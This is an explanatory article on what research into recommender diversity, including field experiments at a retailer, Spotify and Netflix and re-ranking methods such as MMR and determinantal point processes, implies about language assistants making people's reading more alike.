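# What research on recommender diversity says about language assistants that make people's reading more alike

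## Recommenders, assistants and two kinds of diversity

A recommender picks items from a catalogue and ranks them for each user. Recommenders choose the rows of films on a streaming service and the suggested articles under a news story. An assistant, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is a language model that people converse with to get answers, summaries, search results or help with writing.

Researchers have tried for more than twenty years to make the output of recommenders more varied, since a system that learns what people like tends to give them more of it. Assistants have raised a related worry. Many people now get answers, drafts and summaries from the same few models, so what they read and write could become more alike. The older research can help us judge whether diversification, meaning a deliberate change to a system that makes its output more varied, reduced sameness in recommenders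 and left people just as satisfied, and whether to expect the same from assistants. Both answers depend on what "sameness" means. It can mean that the items one person sees are similar to each other, or that different people see similar items, and one can decrease while the other increases.

### How a recommender chooses

A large catalogue holds millions of items, too many to score individually each time somebody opens an app. So the system first uses quick, rough rules to gather perhaps a few hundred candidates, such as items similar to the user's earlier choices, items chosen by people with similar histories (collaborative filtering), and new or popular items. A slower model then scores each candidate, usually by estimating how likely the user is to click on it, play it or buy it. The system sorts the candidates by score and shows the top of the list. Many systems re-rank the list before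 showing it, which means they reorder or replace a few items, for instance because the top five songs are all by one singer.

The user's response to a recommendation becomes training data. A click raises the item's estimated appeal for similar users, and a scroll past lowers it. Users can't click on items they aren't shown, so popular items gather evidence in their favour while obscure ones mostly don't. This is one reason to suspect that recommenders concentrate what people consume. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a randomized trial in an online music store where collaborative filtering lowered the diversity of sales across the store, though an earlier trial by the same team had suggested the opposite.

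### How an assistant writes

An assistant has no catalogue. Its developer first pretrains a model on an enormous body of text, having it repeatedly predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) and adjusting its internal numbers to make the right prediction more likely. The model can then assign probabilities to what comes next after any stretch of text. In the next stage, preference tuning, people or another model judge which of several answers is better, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers like the preferred ones more probable. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, a review of the evidence by Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), notes that preference tuning makes assistants more useful but also narrows their range of style.

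The system answers a question by sampling: it draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, computes new probabilities and draws again until the answer is complete. The user sees only one of the answers this procedure could have produced. Suppose people ask for a bakery name, and the model gives one name a probability of 0.6. Even though each person's answer is drawn separately, about 600 of every 1,000 people who ask will get that name.

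A recommender gives its user a list to choose from, whereas an assistant's user sets the subject. Someone who asks about tax, back pain and Portuguese verbs in one day gets text on all three whatever the model is like, so one person's reading from an assistant can be quite varied even if thousands of other people get nearly the same three answers.

### Who uses assistants, and for what

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Google's Gemini app has passed 1 billion monthly users, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. These figures shouldn't be added together, because they cover different periods and many people use both products. They also don't include everyone who reads machine-written text. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) notes that people also see AI summaries in search engines and messaging apps without opening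 a chatbot.

The best figures on what people ask for come from OpenAI. Each month a language model sorts a sample of a million consumer messages into topics, and OpenAI publishes the shares with random noise added to protect privacy. Most of the September 2026 shares below come from *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026), which took them from OpenAI's spreadsheets. The share for information seeking is a rounded figure from *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026). The descriptions follow the list of categories in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026).

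| Use | Share of messages | What it includes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practical guidance | 28.1% | How-to advice, tutoring, creative ideas, health and self-care |
| Writing | 21.4% | Editing, personal messages, translation, arguments and summaries, fiction |
| Seeking information | about 20% | Specific facts, products to buy, recipes |
| Multimedia | 8.8% | Making, finding or analysing images and other media |
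| Technical help | 4.6% | Programming, calculation, data analysis |

The rest are small talk, personal reflection, role play and messages the classifier could not place. Writing's share has dropped a lot from 34.1% in July 2024, but the total number of messages has grown, so the number of writing requests may well have risen. Work accounts for 32.2% of messages, but its share across all of ChatGPT is probably higher, because OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out company accounts and the coding tool Codex.

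At least one study from outside the company shows a similar pattern. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* used 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, shared by an opt-in panel in the United States. Health was the largest subject, at one conversation in ten. Much of the use was for advice and explanation, on matters where many people have much the same question. People who volunteer their chat logs may not be typical, however.

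Assistants can affect what people produce when they ask for writing or help with it, and what people read when they ask for guidance or information. Assistants could therefore make people more alike in either way.

### Four readers, four topics

Within-person diversity is the variety among the items or texts that one person sees or produces. Between-person diversity is how much these items or texts differ from person to person. For example, a news service might have four readers and four topics (politics, football, cooking and astronomy), and send each reader four articles.

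- **A, one mixed list for all.** Everyone gets the same four articles, one per topic. Each reader sees four topics, but the whole group reads only four different articles.
- **B, a topic each.** One reader gets four articles on politics, another gets four on football, and so on. Each reader sees a single topic, and the group reads sixteen different articles.
- **C, a mixed list each.** Everyone gets one article per topic, and no two readers share an article. Each reader sees four topics, and the group reads sixteen articles.

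An editor who finds the readers in B too narrow and sends them all list A raises within-person diversity to its maximum but eliminates between-person diversity. C shows that the editor could have had both, at least if the service has enough good articles on every topic.

Recommender researchers make a similar distinction between individual diversity, which describes a single user's list, and aggregate diversity, which describes all users' lists together. *Fairness and Diversity in Recommender Systems* (2023) explains that a high level of one does not imply a high level of the other, and *Understanding Diversity in Session-Based Recommendation* (2022) illustrates this with an example very like A. *Testing the Impact of Semantics and Structure on Recommendation Accuracy and Diversity* (2020) reports experiments on two sets of film ratings in which longer lists gave each user more types of film,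 but the variety that the whole group received could stagnate or even fall.

### Putting numbers on variety

Any measure of variety within a list needs a way to decide how similar two items are. A crude one is to give a pair 1 if the items share a topic and 0 if they don't. A finer one uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or item, usually hundreds of numbers long, which a model computes in such a way that similar things lie close together. Cosine similarity then measures how closely two embeddings point the same way: multiply the two lists number by number, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both:

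cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

For the tiny embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. Embeddings that point in the same direction score 1, and those at right angles score 0.

Intra-list similarity is the average similarity between all pairs of items in one list. For a list L of n items:

ILS(L) = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ sim(i, j), summed over every pair of items in L

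Four articles make six pairs. With the crude topic rule, intra-list similarity is 0 for every list in A and C and 1 for every list in B. A higher value means less variety, and the order of the articles doesn't affect the value.

In *Intra-List Similarity and Human Diversity Perceptions of Recommendations*, Jesse, Bauer and Jannach tested whether intra-list similarity matches the variety people perceive. More than 500 participants looked at lists of films or recipes with different levels of intra-list similarity and reported how varied the lists seemed. For both films and recipes, the researchers found a version of the measure that tracked people's impressions well, but a version that worked for one did not necessarily work for the other. A paper that reports lower intra-list similarity has therefore not shown that anyone would notice the difference, unless somebody has checked that version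 of the measure against human judgment.

For the group as a whole, a common choice is the concentration index, or HHI (for Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market). It is the sum of squared shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

Each s is one item's share of everything the group consumed. In A, each of the four articles accounts for four of the sixteen readings, a share of 0.25, so HHI is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. In B and C, each of the sixteen articles has a share of 1/16, so HHI is 16 × (1/16)² = 0.0625.

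| | A: one mixed list for all | B: a topic each | C: a mixed list each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topics per reader | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Different articles in all | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Intra-list similarity (by topic) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Articles that any two readers share | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| HHI over articles | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| HHI over topics | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

HHI equals the chance that two readings picked at random are of the same item. This interpretation also applies to assistants. If the bakery model gives one name a probability of 0.6 and four other names 0.1 each, two strangers who ask will get the same name with probability 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40.

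HHI can also miss complete overlap between readers. If all four readers read the same sixteen articles, HHI would again be 0.0625, as in B and C. HHI measures how consumption spreads over items, and it indicates diversity between people only when they consume similar, small amounts. It is safer to compare people directly, by counting the items they share or averaging the cosine similarity between one person's texts and another's.

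### Filter bubbles and homogenization

Public debate about recommenders has mostly been about B. In 2011 the writer Eli Pariser introduced the term "filter bubble" for the worry that personalization cuts people off from whatever does not fit their existing preferences, leaving too little within-person diversity. Homogenization is a fall in between-person diversity, and A is its extreme case.

Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, tried to pull the two apart with exact definitions. They place every item's genre on a number line. Between-person diversity is then the variance of people's average genres, and within-person diversity is the average variance of genre inside each person's consumption. They define the filter bubble effect as between-person diversity divided by within-person diversity. (They reserve "homogenization" for cases where both kinds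 are low, which is narrower than the usual sense.)

The same arithmetic applies to the toy case if the four topics are numbered 1 to 4. In B, the readers' averages are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which have a variance of 1.25, and the variance within each list is 0, so the filter bubble effect grows without limit. In A, every reader averages 2.5, so the variance between readers is 0 and the effect is 0. By this measure, sending everyone the same mixed list eliminates filter bubbles.

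C also scores 0 between readers, because everyone's average topic is again 2.5 even though no two people read the same article. A measure based on topics therefore cannot distinguish A from C. That may be acceptable for recommenders if the concern is which genres people drift towards. But it would miss the main open question about assistants, which is whether the many people who ask them about the same subjects also get the same text.

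### Engagement and satisfaction

Whether variety has a drawback depends on who is affected and what is measured. Engagement is measured use, such as clicks, plays or viewing time. Satisfaction is how good people find the output, judged by what they say or whether they keep using the service. Companies collect engagement data continuously but have to ask people or wait to learn about satisfaction, so they may be tempted to use clicks to measure both. A viewer may watch four episodes because each one started automatically, and later regret it. The gap between engagement and satisfaction could be wider with assistants, because a person who sends ten messages may be enjoying the conversation or may be failing to get a straight answer. If a more varied list gets slightly fewer clicks this week, people are not necessarily less satisfied with the service.

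Between-person diversity poses a problem on either count because no single user experiences it. A reader in A gets a good, varied list and cannot know that the other three have the same one. If the articles are equally good, that reader should rate A and C alike. Individual ratings could therefore show that switching from A to C did no harm, but they would give a provider no reason to switch.

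## What recommenders do to the variety of what people consume

Companies mostly build recommenders to predict what each person will click on, play or buy. Any change in variety is a side effect, and for years researchers disagreed about whether recommenders would increase or reduce it. Some expected them to lead people from hits to obscure items they would never have found alone, while others expected the hits to become even more popular. Large experiments have since found both effects, and much of the disagreement seems to come from what each experiment compared the recommender with.

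### How popularity feeds on itself

Suppose a streaming service has shown a famous film to 100,000 people, of whom 10,000 played it, and an obscure film to 20 people, of whom 4 played it. The obscure film has the higher play rate, 20% against 10%, but four plays could easily be luck. A sensible system therefore combines each film's record with the play rate of a typical film. If that rate is 5% and the system gives it the weight of 100 showings, its estimate for the obscure film is (4 + 5)/(20 + 100), or 7.5%. The famous film's estimate stays at about 10%, because 100 extra showings barely change a record of 100,000, so the famous film ranks first.

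The famous film therefore gets the next showing too, and the viewer's response adds to its data. The obscure film stays at 20 showings and 7.5%, so the gap in confidence widens after the next round of training. Perhaps one viewer in five would enjoy the obscure film, but the system can't detect this unless it sometimes shows the film despite its lower estimate.

Popularity bias is researchers' term for the tendency to over-recommend items with plenty of data. A feedback loop sustains it, because recommendations change what people do, and what people do becomes the data for the next recommendations. This can happen even when the estimates are reasonable, as 7.5% is after 20 showings. The problem is worse in collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar people have already chosen and so can't recommend an item that nobody has chosen yet.

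### Two models of the loop

Fleder and Hosanagar (2008), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, worked out where such a loop ends up in the simplest possible market. It has two products, white and black, and customers arrive one at a time and buy exactly one. Left alone, each customer would buy white with probability p. The recommender suggests whichever product has sold more so far (it tosses a coin if they are level), and the customer follows the suggestion with probability r. The chance that the next customer buys white is then

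P(white) = p(1 − r) + r while white leads, and p(1 − r) while black leads

In an example with p = 0.7 and r = 0.5, customers left alone would choose white 70% of the time, and half of customers follow the recommender's suggestion. While white leads, that half buys it and so do 70% of the others, so white gets 85% of sales. If black gets ahead early by luck and stays ahead, white gets only 35%. Fleder and Hosanagar proved that white's share settles at one of these two levels. In this example, it settles at 85% about 73% of the time and at 35% otherwise. The HHI would be 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 without a recommender, and with one it averages about 0.69 over the two outcomes.

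The customers in this market all have the same tastes and already know both products, so the recommender can't introduce them to anything new. Fleder and Hosanagar therefore also ran a simulation with 50 customers and 50 products scattered over a map of tastes. Each customer prefers nearby products but knows only some of the mainstream ones and a few close by. Customers can also choose to buy nothing. A recommendation makes the customer permanently aware of a product and temporarily more inclined to buy it.

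They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every product sells equally well and close to 1 if a few products take nearly all the sales:

| What customers see | Gini coefficient of sales |
| --- | --- |
| No recommendations | 0.72 |
| Collaborative filter that marks down popular items | 0.74 |
| Basic collaborative filter | 0.81 |
| List of the five best sellers | 0.85 |

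Even the filter that gave popular items less weight made sales slightly more concentrated on average, although it had the opposite effect in 16% of runs. It also led the average customer to buy a wider range of products, but customers were discovering the same new ones, so sales overall became more concentrated. This might explain why people credit recommenders with broadening their tastes even when overall sales become less diverse.

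The result depends a lot on how persuasive the recommendations are. When they only informed customers that a product existed, the basic filter raised the Gini coefficient by just 1.4%, and the filter that gave popular items less weight lowered it by the same amount. Highly persuasive recommendations raised the firm's sales but led customers to buy products further from their tastes. In that case engagement improved, but satisfaction probably didn't unless customers valued having to search less.

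Chaney and colleagues (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, studied recommenders that train on behaviour their own earlier recommendations have influenced. *T-RECS* (2021), which presents a toolkit for simulating recommenders, lays out the study's assumptions. Every item has a true utility for each user, meaning how much the user would get out of it, but users know this only imperfectly when they choose. An item's position in the list also affects how much attention it gets. At each step, every user picks one item. In one mode the recommender trains once, and in the other it keeps retraining on the choices users make from its lists.

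Some similarity between users is harmless in such a model, since people with similar tastes should get similar items. Chaney and colleagues therefore compared their users with an ideal case in which everyone gets the recommendations that best fit their true preferences. The feedback loop made users more alike than in the ideal case without a corresponding gain in utility, which makes this homogenization more worrying than a shared liking for a good film.

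The size of the effect depends on how strongly real people follow recommendations, which neither model establishes and only experiments with real customers can measure.

### A shop with and without recommendations

Hosanagar later tested the prediction on the Canadian website of a large North American retailer. *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) covers two weeks in August 2013, during which 1,138,238 people viewed at least one of 82,290 products. The site randomly gave about a tenth of its visitors a panel headed "people who viewed this item also viewed" and another tenth a similar panel based on purchases. The rest saw no recommendations.

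Both panels made total sales less diverse, and the panel built from purchases had the larger effect. Among visitors who saw that panel, the best-selling of the shop's several hundred subcategories made up 5.6% of purchases, compared with 2.2% in the group without recommendations. The top five together made up 14.5%, compared with 10.0%.

Individuals did not consistently buy a narrower or wider range of things. In most of the shop's 16 departments, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Among the rest, the range was narrower in some and wider in others. This is weak evidence either way, because only about 1.5% of visitors bought anything and most buyers bought a single item.

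The researchers learned more by looking at which subcategories had buyers in common. In the group with the purchase panel, the top subcategory shared buyers with 61 others, up from 43. People were evidently buying from parts of the shop that were new to them, but similar people were buying from the same new parts, as in Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation.

Buyers who saw the purchase panel bought about 5% more items on average. Purchases in the least popular half of the subcategories also rose, but by less than purchases of the hits. A maker of niche goods might reasonably welcome this recommender even though it reduces the maker's share of the market.

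### Personalized podcasts against popular ones

An experiment at Spotify gave nearly the opposite result. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues studied 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in April and May 2019, all of them saw a row of ten "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home page. For the treatment group, a neural network chose the podcasts based on each person's music listening and demographic details. The control group saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of the same gender, age group and country.

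Personalization raised podcast streams per user by 28.90%. The increase came entirely from more people trying podcasts, about 6.5% of users compared with 4.8% without personalization. People who would have listened anyway streamed slightly less.

Holtz and colleagues measured within-person diversity with entropy, which is 0 if all of someone's listening is in one category and increases as it spreads evenly over more of the thirteen categories. Among people who listened to anything, average entropy was 11.51% lower with personalization. This comparison isn't strictly causal, since personalization also changed who listened, but the estimated drop for people who would have listened either way was 11.29%. Between-person diversity increased, as the typical distance between one listener's mix of categories and the group's average mix grew by 5.96%. Plays also spread over more podcasts, and the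 Gini coefficient fell from 0.692 to 0.642.

The control group was close to case A in the example of the four news readers, at least within each demographic group, because everyone in a group got the same mixed list. Personalization moved listeners some way towards case B, where each person reads a narrower range of news and the range differs from person to person.

The drop in within-person diversity calls for some caution, however. Listeners averaged only about one and a half streams each, which isn't much to measure variety with. Podcasts can also have several category tags, and the researchers split each stream evenly among them. Someone who streams only one podcast, tagged as both comedy and educational, therefore has an entropy of 0.69, which is above the control group's average of 0.62. Some of the decrease could reflect personalized podcasts having fewer tags, and Holtz and colleagues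 say they cannot tell how much.

Once the trial ended, the differences between the groups in streams and in both kinds of diversity shrank quickly, and some disappeared. Spotify removed the row for a while and then gave everyone the personalized version in late May, so only the first few weeks are a clean test of whether habits lasted. Still, two weeks of personalized suggestions don't appear to have changed people's tastes much. This is mildly reassuring, since a company that finds an unwanted effect on variety can probably reverse it by changing its recommendations.

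In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues analysed the listening of more than 100 million paying users in July 2019. They placed songs in an embedding according to how often they appear together in playlists, then scored each user by the average cosine similarity between the user's songs and the centre of those songs. This score accounts for how similar the songs are, which entropy and the Gini coefficient don't do when applied to individual songs. Those two measures give the same score to someone who plays two Beatles songs and one by John Lennon as to someone who plays one song each by Slayer, Enya and Miles Davis.

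Most Spotify users chose more varied music for themselves than the service's algorithms picked for them. Users whose listening became more varied over a year had shifted towards choosing their own music. People with varied listening were also much less likely to leave the service than equally active users with narrower listening. These findings don't show that algorithms narrow people's listening or that variety makes people stay, since people who love music may both explore more and stay longer.

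Anderson and colleagues also ran a randomized test on 540,000 free users, comparing a popularity ranking of songs with two personalized rankings. Personalization brought large short-term gains for everyone, but the gains were larger for people with narrow tastes. A company that judges its recommender by average short-term gains could therefore end up with one that works best for those listeners.

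### Sixty days of improvements at Netflix

Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) analysed the largest and most recent of these experiments, a test on 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers, in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*. Recommendations account for about 80% of viewing on Netflix. All of the researchers worked for the company at the time.

The test was a 60-day holdback, run between February and April 2025. The control group kept the recommender as it stood on the first day, while the treatment group received every improvement Netflix released during the test. The engineers changed the structure and training of the ranking models, the weight that training gave to different user actions, and the features the models used. They also added specialized rankers for particular parts of the app. None of the changes targeted titles by popularity. Netflix was trying to improve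 engagement signals such as plays and thumbs-up ratings, which it uses as a proxy for whether members will stay.

Recommendations became less concentrated, though nobody had set out to diversify them. Their Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) fell by 5.7%, so two recommendations picked at random became 5.7% less likely to be for the same title. The HHI of plays fell by 1.2%. The most popular 5% of titles lost share, nearly all of it to titles between the 50th and 95th percentiles of popularity, which the researchers call the middle tail. The less popular half of the catalogue barely gained.

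#### The popularity-default model

Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model of three titles: a superstar S, a middle-tail title M and a long-tail title L. A viewer's utility from a title is its general appeal plus a personal component, so some viewers like M or L best. The recommender tries to find each viewer's favourite. It succeeds with probability q for that title, and when it fails it recommends the superstar. If p is the share of viewers who like each title best, the superstar's share of recommendations is

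f(S) = p(S) + p(M)(1 − q(M)) + p(L)(1 − q(L))

In a hypothetical market, 50% of viewers like the superstar, S, best, 40% like M best and 10% like L best. The recommender identifies half of M's fans and a tenth of L's, and recommends S to everyone else. S then gets 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.09 = 79% of recommendations. If better technology identifies 60% of M's fans and 12% of L's, S's share drops to 74.8%, while M's rises from 20% to 24% and L's from 1% to 1.2%.

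The superstar is the default for the same statistical reason that the famous film outranked the obscure one. In the more detailed version of the model, the recommender knows each title's general appeal μ and has a noisy signal η of the viewer's personal taste for it. It scores a title as

score = μ + wη, where w = ασ²/(1 + ασ²)

Here σ² is how much personal tastes vary, and α is the precision of the signal, which increases with the quality of the technology and the amount of data on the title. Suppose σ² is 1, S has a general appeal of 1 and M has a general appeal of 0. This viewer's taste adds nothing to S but adds 2 to M, so the viewer would prefer M, by 2 to 1. With a precision of 0.5, w is 1/3, and even a correct signal gives M a score of only 0.67, below S's score of 1, so the recommender picks S. With a precision of 2, w is 2/3 and M scores 1.33, so the recommender picks M.

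Because the model assumes that every mistake is a recommendation of the superstar, it more or less guarantees that fewer mistakes mean less concentration. The evidence that Netflix's mistakes leaned toward popular titles comes from the experiment. In the model's example, even perfect matching would lower the superstar's share of recommendations only to 50%, because half the viewers like it best. Any more variety would require showing some people a title they like less.

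#### What viewers got out of it

Viewing hours rose by 0.37%. The average subscriber also played 1.2% more different titles and watched something on 0.21% more days. These small gains came from 60 days of routine work on a system Netflix has refined for two decades. Aridor and colleagues cite an estimate that going back to the algorithm of ten years ago would reduce the number of days on which subscribers watch something by about 4%, roughly twenty times the change from those 60 days.

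Results on match quality were mixed. The number of titles people watched for at least 15, 30 or 45 minutes (or to the end, if shorter) rose by 1.3%, and the number of positive ratings rose by 0.57%. But the share of started titles that people watched for at least 30 minutes fell slightly, as did the share they rated positively. The shares they watched for at least 15 or 45 minutes didn't change.

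Averages like these can fall even when nobody is worse off. If a suggestion persuades someone to watch a decent film on an evening when they would otherwise have watched nothing, that film lowers an average made up of favourites. Aridor and colleagues tried to separate this extra viewing from switches between titles, but could not establish whether the switches were for better or worse. The safest conclusion is that viewers found more things they liked and the typical title was about as good as before. The test measured use and ratings, and the paper doesn't report whether more members kept their subscriptions.

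### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What the comparison group got | Variety for each person | Variety across the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lee and Hosanagar, online shop, 2013 | No recommendations | No consistent change | Lower |
| Holtz and colleagues, podcasts, 2019 | Popular podcasts for their demographic group | Lower | Higher |
| Aridor and colleagues, Netflix, 2025 | An older version of the same recommender | More different titles | Higher |

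The comparison group probably matters most. In Fleder and Hosanagar's earlier simulation, the same basic filter, with a Gini coefficient of 0.81, made sales more concentrated than no recommendations (0.72) but less concentrated than a best-seller list (0.85). The retailer's control group corresponds to the case with no recommendations, and Spotify's is close to the best-seller list, so both experiments' results could hold for the same kind of recommender. The Netflix test measures only what happens as a good recommender gets slightly better, so it cannot show whether Netflix viewing is more or less concentrated than it would be with no recommender.

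Studies also measure different things. Lee and Hosanagar looked mainly at how sales were distributed, while Holtz and colleagues looked mainly at how people's categories differed. Holtz and colleagues suggest this as one reason the results conflict, but it can't be the whole reason, because their Gini coefficient for podcasts also showed less concentration, the opposite of what happened in the shop. The distinction between within-person and between-person diversity matters more, because the podcast result supports either side of the argument depending on which kind of diversity a reader cares about.

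In a randomized field experiment, researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, compared neural collaborative filtering with deep content filtering, which relies on the products' characteristics. They found that a recommender can raise or lower the diversity of total sales depending on its design, though individual customers' purchases became less diverse.

Aridor and colleagues suggest that the system's maturity also matters. An early system has only enough data to match people with hits, while a better one starts to find the audience for moderately popular titles. The trend across the three experiments in the table fits this account, since the oldest system concentrated sales and the newer ones spread consumption out. But the comparison groups changed along with the technology, so we can't tell from three experiments how much of the difference came from better algorithms.

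The long-run feedback loop remains largely untested. Spotify fixed its podcast recommendations before the trial began, so listeners' choices could not influence them. The retailer's system retrained every three days, but only for two weeks. Netflix's test ran longer, but such tests involve only a small fraction of its members, and titles also gain viewers among members outside the test. If concentration takes years to build up across a whole platform, as it could according to the models, a trial that splits users into two groups for a few weeks would mostly miss it.

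## How recommendation lists are diversified

The changes in variety described so far were side effects, but engineers can also add variety deliberately. They often do this by re-ranking, when few items are left. On the short-video platform that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Full-stage Diversified Recommendation*, the last stage handles only tens of videos. Reordering so few videos takes little computation, but the small number also limits how much variety re-ranking can add. If the earlier stages pass on only football videos, reordering them can't produce a mixed list.

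An example with three news articles is enough to compare the main methods. Relevance here means the system's estimate of how well an article suits a particular reader.

| Article | Topic | Relevance | Similarity to article A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Football | 0.9 | – |
| B | Football | 0.85 | 0.9 |
| C | Economy | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The list has room for two articles. Ranking by relevance alone would select A and B, which are nearly the same story, so a diversification method is used to determine whether C should replace B.

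### Taking turns between topics

The simplest method needs only a relevance score and a topic label for each item. It groups the items by topic, sorts each group by score, and takes the top remaining item from each group in turn until the list is full. Engineers call this round-robin or interleaving. In the example, it picks A and then C.

Verachtert, Falk and Bauer (2026), in *Enhancing Diversity in News Recommendations Increases Click-Through Rates*, describe its use at NU.nl, a large Dutch news site. In their example, a ranking has ten sports articles at the top, followed by three on politics, two more on sports and one on the economy. The resulting list of six articles has this order: sports, politics, economy, sports, politics, sports.

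This method is easy for editors to understand and takes almost no computing time. But it includes a reader's least favourite topic as readily as their favourite. NU.nl has only six topics, and the ones in fourth to sixth place were often irrelevant to the reader. Labels also miss some repetition, since three articles about the same celebrity could count as general news, sports and media. Finer labels didn't solve the problem, because a topic with many subtopics would still have dominated the list of a reader who liked it.

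### Removing the most redundant item

NU.nl's second method compares embeddings of the articles' text instead of using topic labels. It starts with the m most relevant articles and adds up each one's cosine similarity to all the others. It deletes the article with the highest total, recalculates the totals, and repeats until n articles remain. NU.nl sets m to twice n, so it picks five articles from ten candidates. Verachtert and colleagues adapted the method from a 2005 one by Ziegler and colleagues, which merged a relevance ranking with a diversity ranking.

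The method ignores relevance after the first cut, which can lead to odd choices. Suppose articles B and C have a similarity of 0.05. The totals are then 1.0 for A, 0.95 for B and 0.15 for C, so the method deletes A, the reader's best match. Little is lost here because B is almost as good a match and covers almost the same story, but the method doesn't check this. The only safeguard is that every candidate had to be among the top m.

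### Maximal marginal relevance

Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed a method that weighs relevance against repetition at every step. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) builds the list from the top. For each place, it picks the item i with the highest value of

MMR(i) = λ × relevance(i) − (1 − λ) × (i's highest similarity to any item already on the list)

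The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the result is the ordinary ranking by relevance, and at 0 only novelty counts. In the example, A takes first place and the other two compete for second:

| Weight λ | Score of B | Score of C | Second place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.325 | 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.39 | C |
| 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.85 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50 | 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.46 | B |

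The winner changes at a weight of about 0.76, but the formula doesn't show whether a higher or lower weight is better for the reader. Carbonell and Goldstein designed MMR for document search and summaries, and thought users should adjust the weight themselves. They suggested starting at about 0.3 for an overview of a subject, then moving to about 0.7 to concentrate on the important parts. In a recommender, the company running it usually picks the weight.

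A weight that works in one system may also be useless in another, because its effect depends on the scale of the scores. If relevance is a probability of clicking and is typically between 0.02 and 0.05, similarities of up to 0.9 will outweigh it even when relevance has a weight of 0.8. MMR also bases its penalty only on the most similar item on the list, so an article that somewhat resembles five earlier ones gets no larger penalty than if it resembled only one.

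### Determinantal point processes

Wilhelm, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes*, argued that simple rules poorly model how much variety users want. They instead used a determinantal point process (DPP), which scores whole sets of items, and trained it on examples of users' preferences.

A DPP starts with a square table of numbers, a matrix, that has one row and one column per item. In a common version, each item's own entry is its relevance squared, and the entry for a pair is the product of the two relevances and their similarity. The probability of picking a set is proportional to the determinant of the part of the matrix that belongs to that set. For two items with relevances q₁ and q₂ and similarity s, the determinant is

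det = q₁² × q₂² × (1 − s²)

For A and B this is 0.9² × 0.85² × (1 − 0.9²), or about 0.11. For A and C it is 0.9² × 0.6² × (1 − 0.1²), or about 0.29, so A and C are the better pair. A and B would be better only if C's relevance were below about 0.37.

The determinant can also be understood geometrically if each article is drawn as an arrow whose length is its relevance, with a small angle between similar articles. For two articles, the determinant is the square of the area of the parallelogram their arrows span. For a larger set, it is the square of the corresponding volume. Even long arrows span little area if they point in almost the same direction, and two identical articles span none, so a DPP never picks both.

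There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 items from 100, far too many to compare. Systems therefore build the set greedily, each time adding the item that increases the determinant most. *Representation Online Matters* (2023), on diversification at Pinterest, also describes comparing each candidate with only the last few items on the list, since people may tolerate similar items that are further apart. *Personalized Re-ranking for Improving Diversity in Live Recommender Systems* (2020) adds a parameter that trades relevance against diversity, much like λ in MMR. Designers can also use a DPP to pursue a social goal. *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes* (Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of one at France's pass Culture, as part of an effort to broaden users' cultural habits.

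These methods depend on the definition of similarity. Wilhelm and colleagues warn that a model whose measure of diversity doesn't match people's perceptions can easily make the recommendations seem worse. The designer also has to decide which differences count, because a list can contain many styles of dress and still show only people with similar skin tones. According to *Designing Inclusive Platforms*, Pinterest's system for suggesting similar images picked up the skin tone of the people in them, so someone who clicked on a dress worn by a light-skinned model mostly saw more light-skinned models. Pinterest then used a DPP to vary skin tone specifically.

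### Covering what the person might want

Similar items aren't always redundant. Someone who opens YouTube to learn yoga may be happy with several yoga videos. The main difficulty is uncertainty about why the person came. In *Beyond Item Dissimilarities*, Wang, Soldo and colleagues (2024) therefore start with an estimate of the user's intent. They fill the first place in the list with a video that suits the estimate, then revise the estimate as if the user had rejected that video.

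Suppose the system assigns a probability of 0.6 to our reader wanting football and 0.4 to their wanting economic news, and treat relevance as the chance that someone who wants the topic will enjoy the article. Article A scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and takes first place. If the reader rejects such a good football article, they probably didn't want football, so its probability drops to 0.6 × (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.54), or 0.13, and that of economic news rises to 0.87. B now scores only 0.13 × 0.85 = 0.11, while C scores 0.87 × 0.6 = 0.52 and takes second place.

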